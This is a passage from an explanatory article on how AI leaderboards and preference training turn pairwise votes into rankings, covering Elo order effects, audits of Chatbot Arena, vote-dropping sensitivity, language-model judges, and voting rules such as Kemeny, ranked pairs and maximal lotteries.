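| C beats A, B beats C, A beats B | 1,001.5 | 999.2 | 999.3 |

The model that wins the last game ranks first, whatever the order of the games. A joint Bradley–Terry fit gives all three models the same score in any order, because each won one game and lost one.

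The gaps in the table are small, but playing more games does not remove the problem. If two equally good models keep playing with K at 32, the gap between their Elo ratings will keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 75 points. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this both the benefit and the drawback of updating after each result. The ratings never settle, but they can track a player who improves. A joint fit to all the results converges on the true scores as games accumulate, if such scores exist.

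*Elo Uncovered* (2023) proposes testing for order effects by shuffling the same 1,000 results many times and recomputing the ratings. *When Elo Lies* (2026), a study of language models in programming contests, concludes that the order of submissions, the choice of contests and the models' randomness can produce drastically different ratings for the same model. It recommends fixing the order and repeating the runs. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for answers to scientific questions, uses a Bradley–Terry fit because Elo ratings can depend on the order of the comparisons.

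### What reweighting can repair

A joint fit still depends on which pairs are compared and how often. In the example from the section on reward models, comparing one pair in a cycle ten times as often as the others turned a three-way tie into a ranking. On Arena's scale, that ranking would put one model about 30 points above another that usually beats it.

According to Arena's policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site samples the models. In this example, weights that make every pair count equally do restore the tie. But they cannot supply missing votes, and the fit does not reveal when votes on a missing pair would have contradicted it. Pairs with few or no votes are a practical concern on a long list. One public set of Arena data has 57,477 votes on 64 models, an average of about 29 votes for each possible pair.

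Weighting every pair equally also means ranking models by Borda score, so the ranking can still depend on which models are in the data. Arena found that the weights widened its confidence intervals, since a few votes on a rarely compared pair now count for more.

### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit of the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025, they asked anonymous models on the site who had made them, and counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. A company could test many variants and publish only the best score.

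Publishing only the highest score among several variants inflates that score even if all the variants are equally good. If each of 27 scores has a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from twenty in another.

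In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives an effect of similar size, since the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would therefore start about 14 points too high.

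Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals extend about 20 points in each direction, so a 17-point gap is ordinary sampling error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it may reflect a real difference in how much voters liked them.

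Private testing therefore lets a company choose which variant joins the public list, and the chosen variant tends to be one whose test score was raised by sampling error. If the variants differ in quality, the company also picks a better model, which LMArena considers a benefit. Arena still allows several private variants per company. Since September 2025, it has labeled the score of an anonymously tested model preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

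### Unequal sampling and retired models

Some models also appear far more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that a Google or OpenAI model could appear in 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small company Reka. They found no evidence that the site was using the sampling rule from its original paper. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors better answers.

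Unequal sampling can distort the ranking when preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Three months after the audit appeared, Arena introduced its current weights, which should remove much of this distortion for pairs with enough votes. Neither Arena nor the audit measured how large the distortion had been.

A company whose models appear often also gets more of the visitors' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that this test used 500 fixed requests and a language-model judge, not Arena's voters. The gain, whatever its size, comes from changing the models, so it is not an agenda effect.

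Retiring models is closer to an agenda effect. A retired model's score rests on old requests, while its rivals are also scored on new ones. The two sets of requests can differ, since the share in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the official list of retired models named only 47.

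Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two tasks, with the second task gradually replacing the first. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Their design made this likely, because one rival beat the retired model 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Still, the simulation reveals a fault that weights for each pair of models cannot fix, because counting an old battle more heavily does not show how the retired model would have handled the new requests.

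Another simulation limited which pairs among seven models could meet. After 2,000 battles, four of the seven were ranked incorrectly, while a plan that allowed more pairings ranked all seven correctly with the same number of battles. If a plan splits the models into groups that never meet, the votes contain no information about how one group compares with another.

### Dropping a handful of votes

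Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes would have to be dropped to change which language model ranks first. Testing every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two language models. They then dropped the most influential votes and refitted the ranking model to confirm the change.

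| Data | Votes dropped to change first place | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 games | 0.02% |

In the two Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. The losses were surprising, and a loss affects a score more when the fitted model gave it a low probability.

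Dropping one very surprising loss raises the score of a model with about 1,800 votes, the average in these data, by less than half a point. The model that moved into first place had more votes than any other. Two votes could change the order only because the leaders were less than a point apart, a gap that sampling error alone could have produced. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert voters and carefully written questions made MT-bench more stable. MT-bench also ranks only six models, so its leaders may be further apart.

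Publishing confidence intervals is a partial remedy. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that reversing two neighboring models so clearly that their intervals no longer overlapped took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as reversing their scores. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, reversing the scores required dropping 2 votes, while reversing the models with no overlap between their intervals required dropping 19. That is still a tiny share of the data, but the researchers chose the votes for their effect. When they dropped, added or reversed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking hardly changed.

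An agenda specifies the comparisons before anyone knows the results. Huang and colleagues, like Oyarhoseini and colleagues, chose which votes to drop by looking at who had won. Dropping votes changes which comparisons enter the fit, but counting this as an agenda effect would be misleading.

### Removing a model

Oyarhoseini and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the list of entrants. They dropped the model whose removal should change the ranking most, along with all its battles. In the Arena data, that model accounted for 6.2% of the votes. Without it, 28 of the other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. But Kendall's τ fell by only 0.03, which means that about 29 of the remaining 1,953 pairs of models switched order.

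Some of those switches may be noise. Removing the model also removes thousands of votes that helped connect its rivals, and nearly tied models can trade places for that reason alone. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have had to compare this result with the result of removing a random 6.2% of the votes across all models. The test also doesn't show what happens when Arena retires a model, because Arena keeps that model's old battles in its fit.

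*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) also addressed the list of entrants, by correcting the fit for battles between related models, such as two versions from one family. On one set of Arena votes, the correction moved scores by an average of 2.2 points and no model by more than three places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the correction applied to few of them. In a newer data set, a correction based on how similar the models' answers were moved some scores by up to 21 points.

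These corrections show how analyzing the same votes differently changes the ranking. They do not show how voters would choose if a near copy of one answer were added as a third option, because Arena's visitors see only two answers. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* therefore gave four language-model judges sets of three answers. In one of these tests, two judges showed a clear shift and the other two did not.

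### Manipulated votes

Other researchers have studied whether someone could change the ranking on purpose. According to Huang and colleagues, Min and colleagues found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could change the top ranks. A separate team showed that an attacker can often tell which model wrote an anonymous answer, and can then vote for or against a chosen model.

Careless voters have a milder effect. Huang and colleagues report that, in a study by Zhao and colleagues, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. Both kinds of vote change what the judges report but not the comparison plan, so these are problems of unreliable judges, not agenda effects. Arena now removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns and discards conversations in which a visitor tries to make a model reveal its name.

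Huang and colleagues describe one attack that does work by changing the list of entrants. On leaderboards that rank models by average win rate, a company can enter many models slightly weaker than its main one. The main model rises in the ranking by collecting easy wins over them, just as Right gained from Right-2 in the first section.

### Changing the judge instead of the agenda

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, took 4,000 Arena battles among nine models and had five language-model judges decide each one, with the answers shown in both orders. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each judge's verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the human votes on the same battles.

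| Judge | Kendall's τ with the human ranking | Pairs in opposite order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that the median τ would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. They dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as a logistical reason. They also ran GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning turned off, so its low figure may not reflect what the model can do. Without Luna, the median is 0.78, still below the prediction.

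Each battle has only one human vote, so the human ranking contains noise too. Random disagreements at each judge's overall rate could have produced any of the five τ values. But the judges also had consistent preferences, which more verdicts from the same judge would not remove. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favored models from their own companies more than human voters did, while Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models. On 23 pairs where human voters clearly preferred one model, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably matched the human result on 22 with samples of 25 verdicts. Opus failed to do so on eight and Luna on 16, even with the largest samples tested.

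Every judge saw the same battles, so the differences between judges are not agenda effects, but they help put the size of agenda effects in perspective. Changing from human voters to the median judge reversed the order of 17% of the pairs. Removing the most influential model from the Arena data reversed about 1.5%. In the experiment with homeless families, comparing a new random selection of pairs reversed about 6% with the least stable judge. In *SABER-MATH*, the Swiss system and the round robin also ordered 6% of pairs differently.

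The comparison is rough because nine strong models are harder to separate than 64 models that range from excellent to poor, so a small disturbance reverses a larger share of their pairs. The choice of judge also matters a great deal. The two judges closest to the human voters reversed 6% of the pairs, about as many as a change of comparison plan did in those other experiments.

### What recorded votes cannot separate

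Researchers can reweight Arena's votes, drop some of them, or remove a model, but they cannot recover votes that nobody cast. Each request normally goes to two models, so the data rarely show how the same visitor would have judged a third answer. If the votes on three models form a cycle, the cause could be a real cycle in people's preferences, or it could be that different visitors judged the three pairs, on different requests and in different months.

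A change Arena made in 2026 shows how these causes get mixed. In March, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model conversations into battles, and since May it has counted those votes. The new battles come from longer, harder conversations that involve more programming. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, and it added corrections for both. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly. A shift could come from the new requests, the new voters, the corrections or which models happened to be paired.

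Only the leaderboard's operator can run a clean test. The operator would randomly assign visitors to one of two comparison plans over the same weeks, with the same models, and fit each group's votes in the same way. To measure sampling error, the operator would also need two groups under the same plan. Any difference between the plans beyond the usual difference between those two groups would be an agenda effect. The operator could test the effect of the list of entrants in the same way, by adding a near copy of one model for half the visitors.

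## Rules that use all comparisons at once

A leaderboard needs a rule for turning votes into a ranking, even when every pair has plenty of votes. The choice of rule matters most when the votes contain cycles. Suppose 35 voters have compared four options, with these results.

| Result | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| C beats A | 23–12 | 11 |
| A beats B | 22–13 | 9 |
| D beats C | 21–14 | 7 |
| A beats D | 20–15 | 5 |
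| B beats D | 19–16 | 3 |
| B beats C | 18–17 | 1 |

All four options are in the top cycle, so a chair who used the linear plan with sincere voters could make any of them win. The rules below use the whole table instead.

### Three rules, three answers

*Copeland's rule* counts victories. A and B have two each, while C and D have one each, so A and B tie for first place.

*Kemeny's rule* selects the ranking that contradicts the majority results by the smallest total margin. Aazami and Bray (2025) prove in *p-Orderings* that each option in that ranking must beat the one directly below it, because otherwise swapping the two would reduce the total. Only five of the 24 possible rankings meet this condition.

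| Ranking | Results it contradicts | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | D over C, B over C | 8 |
| D, C, A, B | A over D, B over D, B over C | 9 |
| A, B, D, C | C over A | 11 |
| B, D, C, A | A over B, A over D | 14 |
| B, C, A, D | A over B, D over C | 16 |

C therefore wins under Kemeny's rule.

*Ranked pairs*, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, starts with the largest margin and works down, keeping each result unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It keeps C over A, A over B and D over C, which together give the ranking D, C, A, B. The three remaining results all contradict that ranking, so the rule drops them and D wins.

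None of these rules uses the order in which the votes took place. Ranked pairs goes through the results one by one, but the margins determine that sequence, and the chair cannot change it except perhaps through a tie-break between equal margins. Whoever picks the rule can influence the outcome instead, because every option here comes first or ties for first under one of the three. A group would therefore be wise to settle the rule before it sees the votes.

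Aazami and Bray trace much of the disagreement to how heavily a large margin should count. They raise each contradicted margin to some power, add the results, and choose the ranking with the smallest sum. A power of 1 gives Kemeny's rule. A power close to 0 in effect counts the number of contradicted results, which gives A, B, D, C because that ranking contradicts only one. If all the margins differ, a high enough power always gives the same ranking as ranked pairs. Squaring is enough in this example, because Kemeny's ranking then has a sum of 49 + 1 = 50, while D, C, A, B has a sum of 25 + 9 + 1 = 35.

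### Deleting and copying options

Deleting a losing option can still change the winner. If C drops out, A beats both B and D, so A replaces D as the winner under ranked pairs and no longer ties with B under Copeland's rule. If A drops out, B beats both C and D and replaces C as Kemeny's winner. As the three-voter cycle showed, no rule that follows the majority on every pair can always avoid this. Under Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs, however, deleting the last-placed option always leaves the others in the same order.

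The two rules differ in how they treat clones. Suppose a language-model judge picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and C over A 80% of the time. Here a margin is the difference between the two options' shares, so the margins are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Both rules reverse the result between A and B, which has the smallest margin, and rank the options B, C, A.

Now suppose somebody adds two exact copies of A. Ranking B above all three versions of A overrides margins totaling 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, while ranking C above B overrides a margin of only 0.4. Kemeny's rule therefore switches from B to C, although neither was copied. Ranked pairs still chooses B, because it compares margins one at a time without adding them up.

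### Choosing by lottery

Another way to deal with a cycle is to choose at random, with probabilities that depend on the margins. The probabilities come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option. If one names A and the other names B, the first player gains 0.2 points and the second loses 0.2. A player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who names whatever beats it. A *maximal lottery* is a random strategy that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. It is an equilibrium strategy of the game, and John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

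Let a, b and c be the probabilities of naming A, B and C. The average gain depends on what the opponent names:

- against A: 0.6c − 0.2b
- against B: 0.2a − 0.4c
- against C: 0.4b − 0.6a

None of these can be negative. The lottery also breaks even against itself, so in a cycle of three they must all be zero. Then b = 3c and a = 2c, and because the probabilities add up to 1, a = 1/3, b = 1/2 and c = 1/6. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

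The judge's win rates add up to 210%, which no mixture of consistent rankings could produce. But halving all three margins gives the same lottery, and voters with consistent rankings can produce the halved margins.

Gaining support can lower an option's probability of winning the lottery. If A's margin over B doubles to 0.4, A's probability falls from 33% to 29%. A's larger win makes B a worse choice, which raises the probability of C, and C beats A. Under ranked pairs, the winner can never lose first place by gaining support.

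### What independence means for a lottery

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that maximal lotteries also have two properties that are hard to combine. *Population-consistency* means that if two groups would separately choose the same lottery, the combined group would choose it too. *Composition-consistency* means that adding clones does not change the probability of any other option, and that the clones divide their combined probability as they would if they were the only options. In the example, A and its copies would together keep A's 1/3, B would keep its 1/2 and C its 1/6.

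Only very indecisive rules have both properties without using lotteries, and maximal lotteries are the only kind of lottery that has both. The original proof treated the electorate as a set of fractions. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended the result to ordinary groups of voters. The guarantee covers only clones that every voter ranks next to each other, so it does not apply to near copies if any voter places another option between them.

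Brandl and colleagues also showed that maximal lotteries satisfy versions of contraction and expansion consistency. Deleting an option that has no chance of selection leaves the lottery unchanged, but deleting one with a small chance can change it substantially. In the example, C has a probability of 1/6. Without C, A beats B, so A's probability rises to 1 and B's falls from 1/2 to zero. This does not violate contraction consistency, because the old lottery included C and is no longer available.

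Brandl and Brandt (2017) proved in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that the same method satisfies a form of Arrow's IIA. The group's preference between two lotteries depends only on how its members rank the options in them. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out because the group's preferences may contain cycles, though some lottery is always at least as good as every other. The proof assumes that each person prefers the lottery more likely to give them the better option when one option is drawn from each.

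A lottery can also be a plan for dividing something. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates consider four national budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The solution combines one sixth of A, one sixth of B and two thirds of C, which gives education 25% of the money and health 30%. The fourth budget gets no weight, so withdrawing it would not change the result. Brandl and Brandt caution that their assumption about preferences fits budgets less well than lotteries, because it does not allow for diminishing returns from extra spending.

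### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses this kind of game to train language models. Developers replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. They train the language model to win as often as possible against its strongest opponent. At the equilibrium, no other model beats it more than half the time. One algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a blend of its current and original versions. The paper tests its algorithms on summarizing text.

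The chance of winning is one half plus half the margin, so this game has the same equilibria as the game on margins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the result is a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two answers choose at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that this holds for a fixed prompt with a finite set of answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers normally include such a penalty, so they get an approximation.

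Maura-Rivero and colleagues also ran their colour tests with self-play preference optimization, a method from this family. Unlike standard training, it produced blue almost every time, with or without green. On the three-way cycle, it produced each colour about a third of the time instead of settling on one.

The blue result is presented as evidence of independence from irrelevant alternatives, but theory already guaranteed that removing green would make no difference, because blue was the Condorcet winner. Removing a colour from the three-way cycle would have been a harder test, because one of the remaining colours should then rise from a third to nearly 100% and the other should almost disappear.

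Making the training converge is a separate problem. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible source of instability in a simple form of self-play. It proposes a stabilized algorithm, proves that the algorithm converges, and applies it to language models.

### How often a long list has a winner

A Nash-trained model varies its answers only if there is no Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies how likely it is that there is no Condorcet winner when at least three people independently rank a growing list of answers. In the paper's model, some answers can be more popular than others, up to a fixed ratio.

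The chance of having no cycle anywhere on the list provably shrinks exponentially as answers are added. When there is a cycle, a reward model cannot match every majority result. The chance of having a Condorcet winner also falls toward zero, but more slowly. With three people it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so a list four times as long has about half the chance. With many people the rate approaches one over the number of answers.

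Almost all the public elections described earlier had a Condorcet winner, but they had many voters and few candidates. A language model can write thousands of answers for a handful of annotators to judge, so in this respect AI training is closer to the theorem's setting than to elections. But real answers range from excellent to useless, which makes the assumption of a fixed ratio less realistic, and a cycle among bad answers does no harm if a good answer beats them all.

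A Nash-trained model mixes answers because of cycles in majority preferences, and a large minority does not create a cycle by itself. This limits the argument by Liu, Long and colleagues that mixing helps preserve minority preferences. If 51% of people prefer one answer to every alternative, an ideal Nash-trained model gives that answer every time, so the other 49% never get an answer they prefer, even if they ask for ten. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy offering k answers can achieve a win rate of k/(k + 1), but that repeated sampling from the Nash policy does not generally bring its win rate close to 100%.

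### Answers in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues make this objection to both standard training and Nash learning in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). They want each answer's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data cannot determine that share exactly, because groups with different favourites can produce identical pairwise results. But the data do set an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer red to blue, at most 40% can have red as their favourite.

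Their method finds each option's lowest share in any comparison and chooses the option with probability proportional to that share. In the colour example, the lowest shares are 60% for blue, 40% for red and zero for green. The model should therefore answer blue 60% of the time and red 40%, which happens to match exactly the shares of people who like each colour best.

But the method is vulnerable to clones. If the options include an exact copy of red, and people split evenly between the two versions, each version has a lowest share of 40%. Their combined probability rises to 80/140, or 57%, and blue's falls to 43%. A maximal lottery would still choose blue every time.

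Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people preferred a method's choice to a random film, and the smallest fraction of its proportional share that any film received.

| Method | Wins against a random film | Fraction of proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learning | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 60% | 0.49 |

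No rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also guarantee every group some of its share, so Kim and colleagues added a setting that lets developers trade one aim against the other. When they trained a small language model on ordinary instructions, the proportional method's win rate was less than one percentage point below that of a standard method. The worst-treated group's fraction rose from 0.13 to 0.14 when people differed in expertise and from 0.38 to 0.50 when they differed in preferred style. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers, which added noise to these figures.

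### The cost of a complete table

All the voting rules in this section require a full round robin because they use the margin for every pair. Nash learning avoids this by using a preference model to predict the missing comparisons, but those predictions can be wrong. Measuring margins in votes can also let the comparison plan affect the result again, since comparing C with A ten times as often would make C's margin ten times as large. Using percentages fixes this, as reweighting did for Bradley–Terry fits, but a percentage based on four votes is still unreliable.

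Ranked pairs and maximal lotteries are easy to compute. Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, and 18 options have more than six quadrillion possible rankings. The best-known exact methods avoid checking every ranking, but their running time still roughly doubles with each added option.

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, found a fast exact method for one class of cyclic preferences. They weigh each result by its log-odds and give every option two numbers, x and y, instead of one score. The log-odds of option 1 beating option 2 are

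x₁y₂ − y₁x₂.

If y is 1 for every option, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Other values allow cycles.

The method treats each option's pair of numbers as an arrow. It lays these arrows end to end and adds one more to close the path into a loop. The area inside the loop measures how well the order of the arrows agrees with the preferences, and sorting the arrows by direction makes this area as large as possible. The best ranking follows the sorted order, starting just after the added arrow. Finding the ranking for 18 options took about 50 microseconds once the two numbers for each option were known, about 8,400 times faster than an exact search.

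Liu, Chen and Yan applied the method to 3,600 small tables of verdicts by language-model judges. Each table covered seven AI systems of similar ability and five questions, and 35% of the tables contained a cycle. With so few questions, some of those cycles must be noise. Two numbers per system accounted for 89% of the variation in the log-odds. On the tables with cycles, the method's shortfall from the best possible Kemeny total was 44% smaller than that of Borda rankings. That comparison uses Kemeny's standard, so it cannot show that the method's rankings were better in any other sense. Over all the tables, Copeland's rule did slightly better than the new method.

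An exact solution to a noisy table is not always the best estimate of the truth. In simulations where the two-number model was correct and each pair had 64 observations, simplifying the data to fit the model gave a better ranking in 86% of cases than solving the raw table exactly. The method also needs data on every pair, so it does not directly apply to leaderboards with missing comparisons.

### Random answers, missing scores and strong feelings

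Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a president by lottery would be highly controversial. They consider lotteries more suitable for small, repeated decisions, such as where colleagues eat lunch. Maximal lotteries involve chance only when there is no Condorcet winner, and in simulations with up to 30 options they included fewer than four on average. Randomness is less new in a language model, which already generates text partly at random, but two users with the same question could still get opposing recommendations.

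Developers also lose the single score that a reward model gives each answer, which lets them discard bad answers without comparing them with others. The two-number model still describes each option separately, but measures how good it is only relative to others. A maximal lottery does not rank the options it leaves out, which may be acceptable in evaluations that only need to identify the strongest systems. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) both apply maximal lotteries to AI evaluation.

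A more serious loss is that pairwise choices do not record how strong people's preferences are (see the section on reward models). Borda scores have the same weakness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* partly defends maximal lotteries by proving a limit on how much total utility they can lose in the worst case. To do much better, developers would have to ask people how much they care and decide how to compare different people's answers.

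### Borda or the majority

In the colour example, Borda's rule chooses red and majority rule chooses blue. Supporters of Borda's rule can point out that everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Supporters of majority rule can reply that red wins only because green is on the list, and nobody ranks green first.

Borda uses more information than Copeland's rule, which ignores margins, but not more than Kemeny, ranked pairs or maximal lotteries, so its supporters' common claim that it "uses more information" is only partly true. All four use the same table of pairwise margins, since an option's Borda score depends only on its average margin against the others. Once an option beats all its rivals, the other three rules ignore how badly each rival did against the rest, while Borda still counts those results.

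An advantage of Borda is that if two groups choose the same option by Borda score, the combined group does too. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule without lotteries can guarantee this and also always choose the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries can do both, which Brandl and colleagues describe as one possible resolution of the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. This resolution will not satisfy someone who thinks red is the better compromise, because the maximal lottery gives blue a 100% chance.

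A more practical way to choose between the standards is to consider why the five people disagree. If they were all trying to judge the same thing, such as which of three proofs is correct, their disagreements would be due to error. Red's unanimous wins over green would then be evidence of red's quality, and Borda's rule counts them. If the five have different tastes, their opinions of green are not evidence about whether the group should have red or blue.
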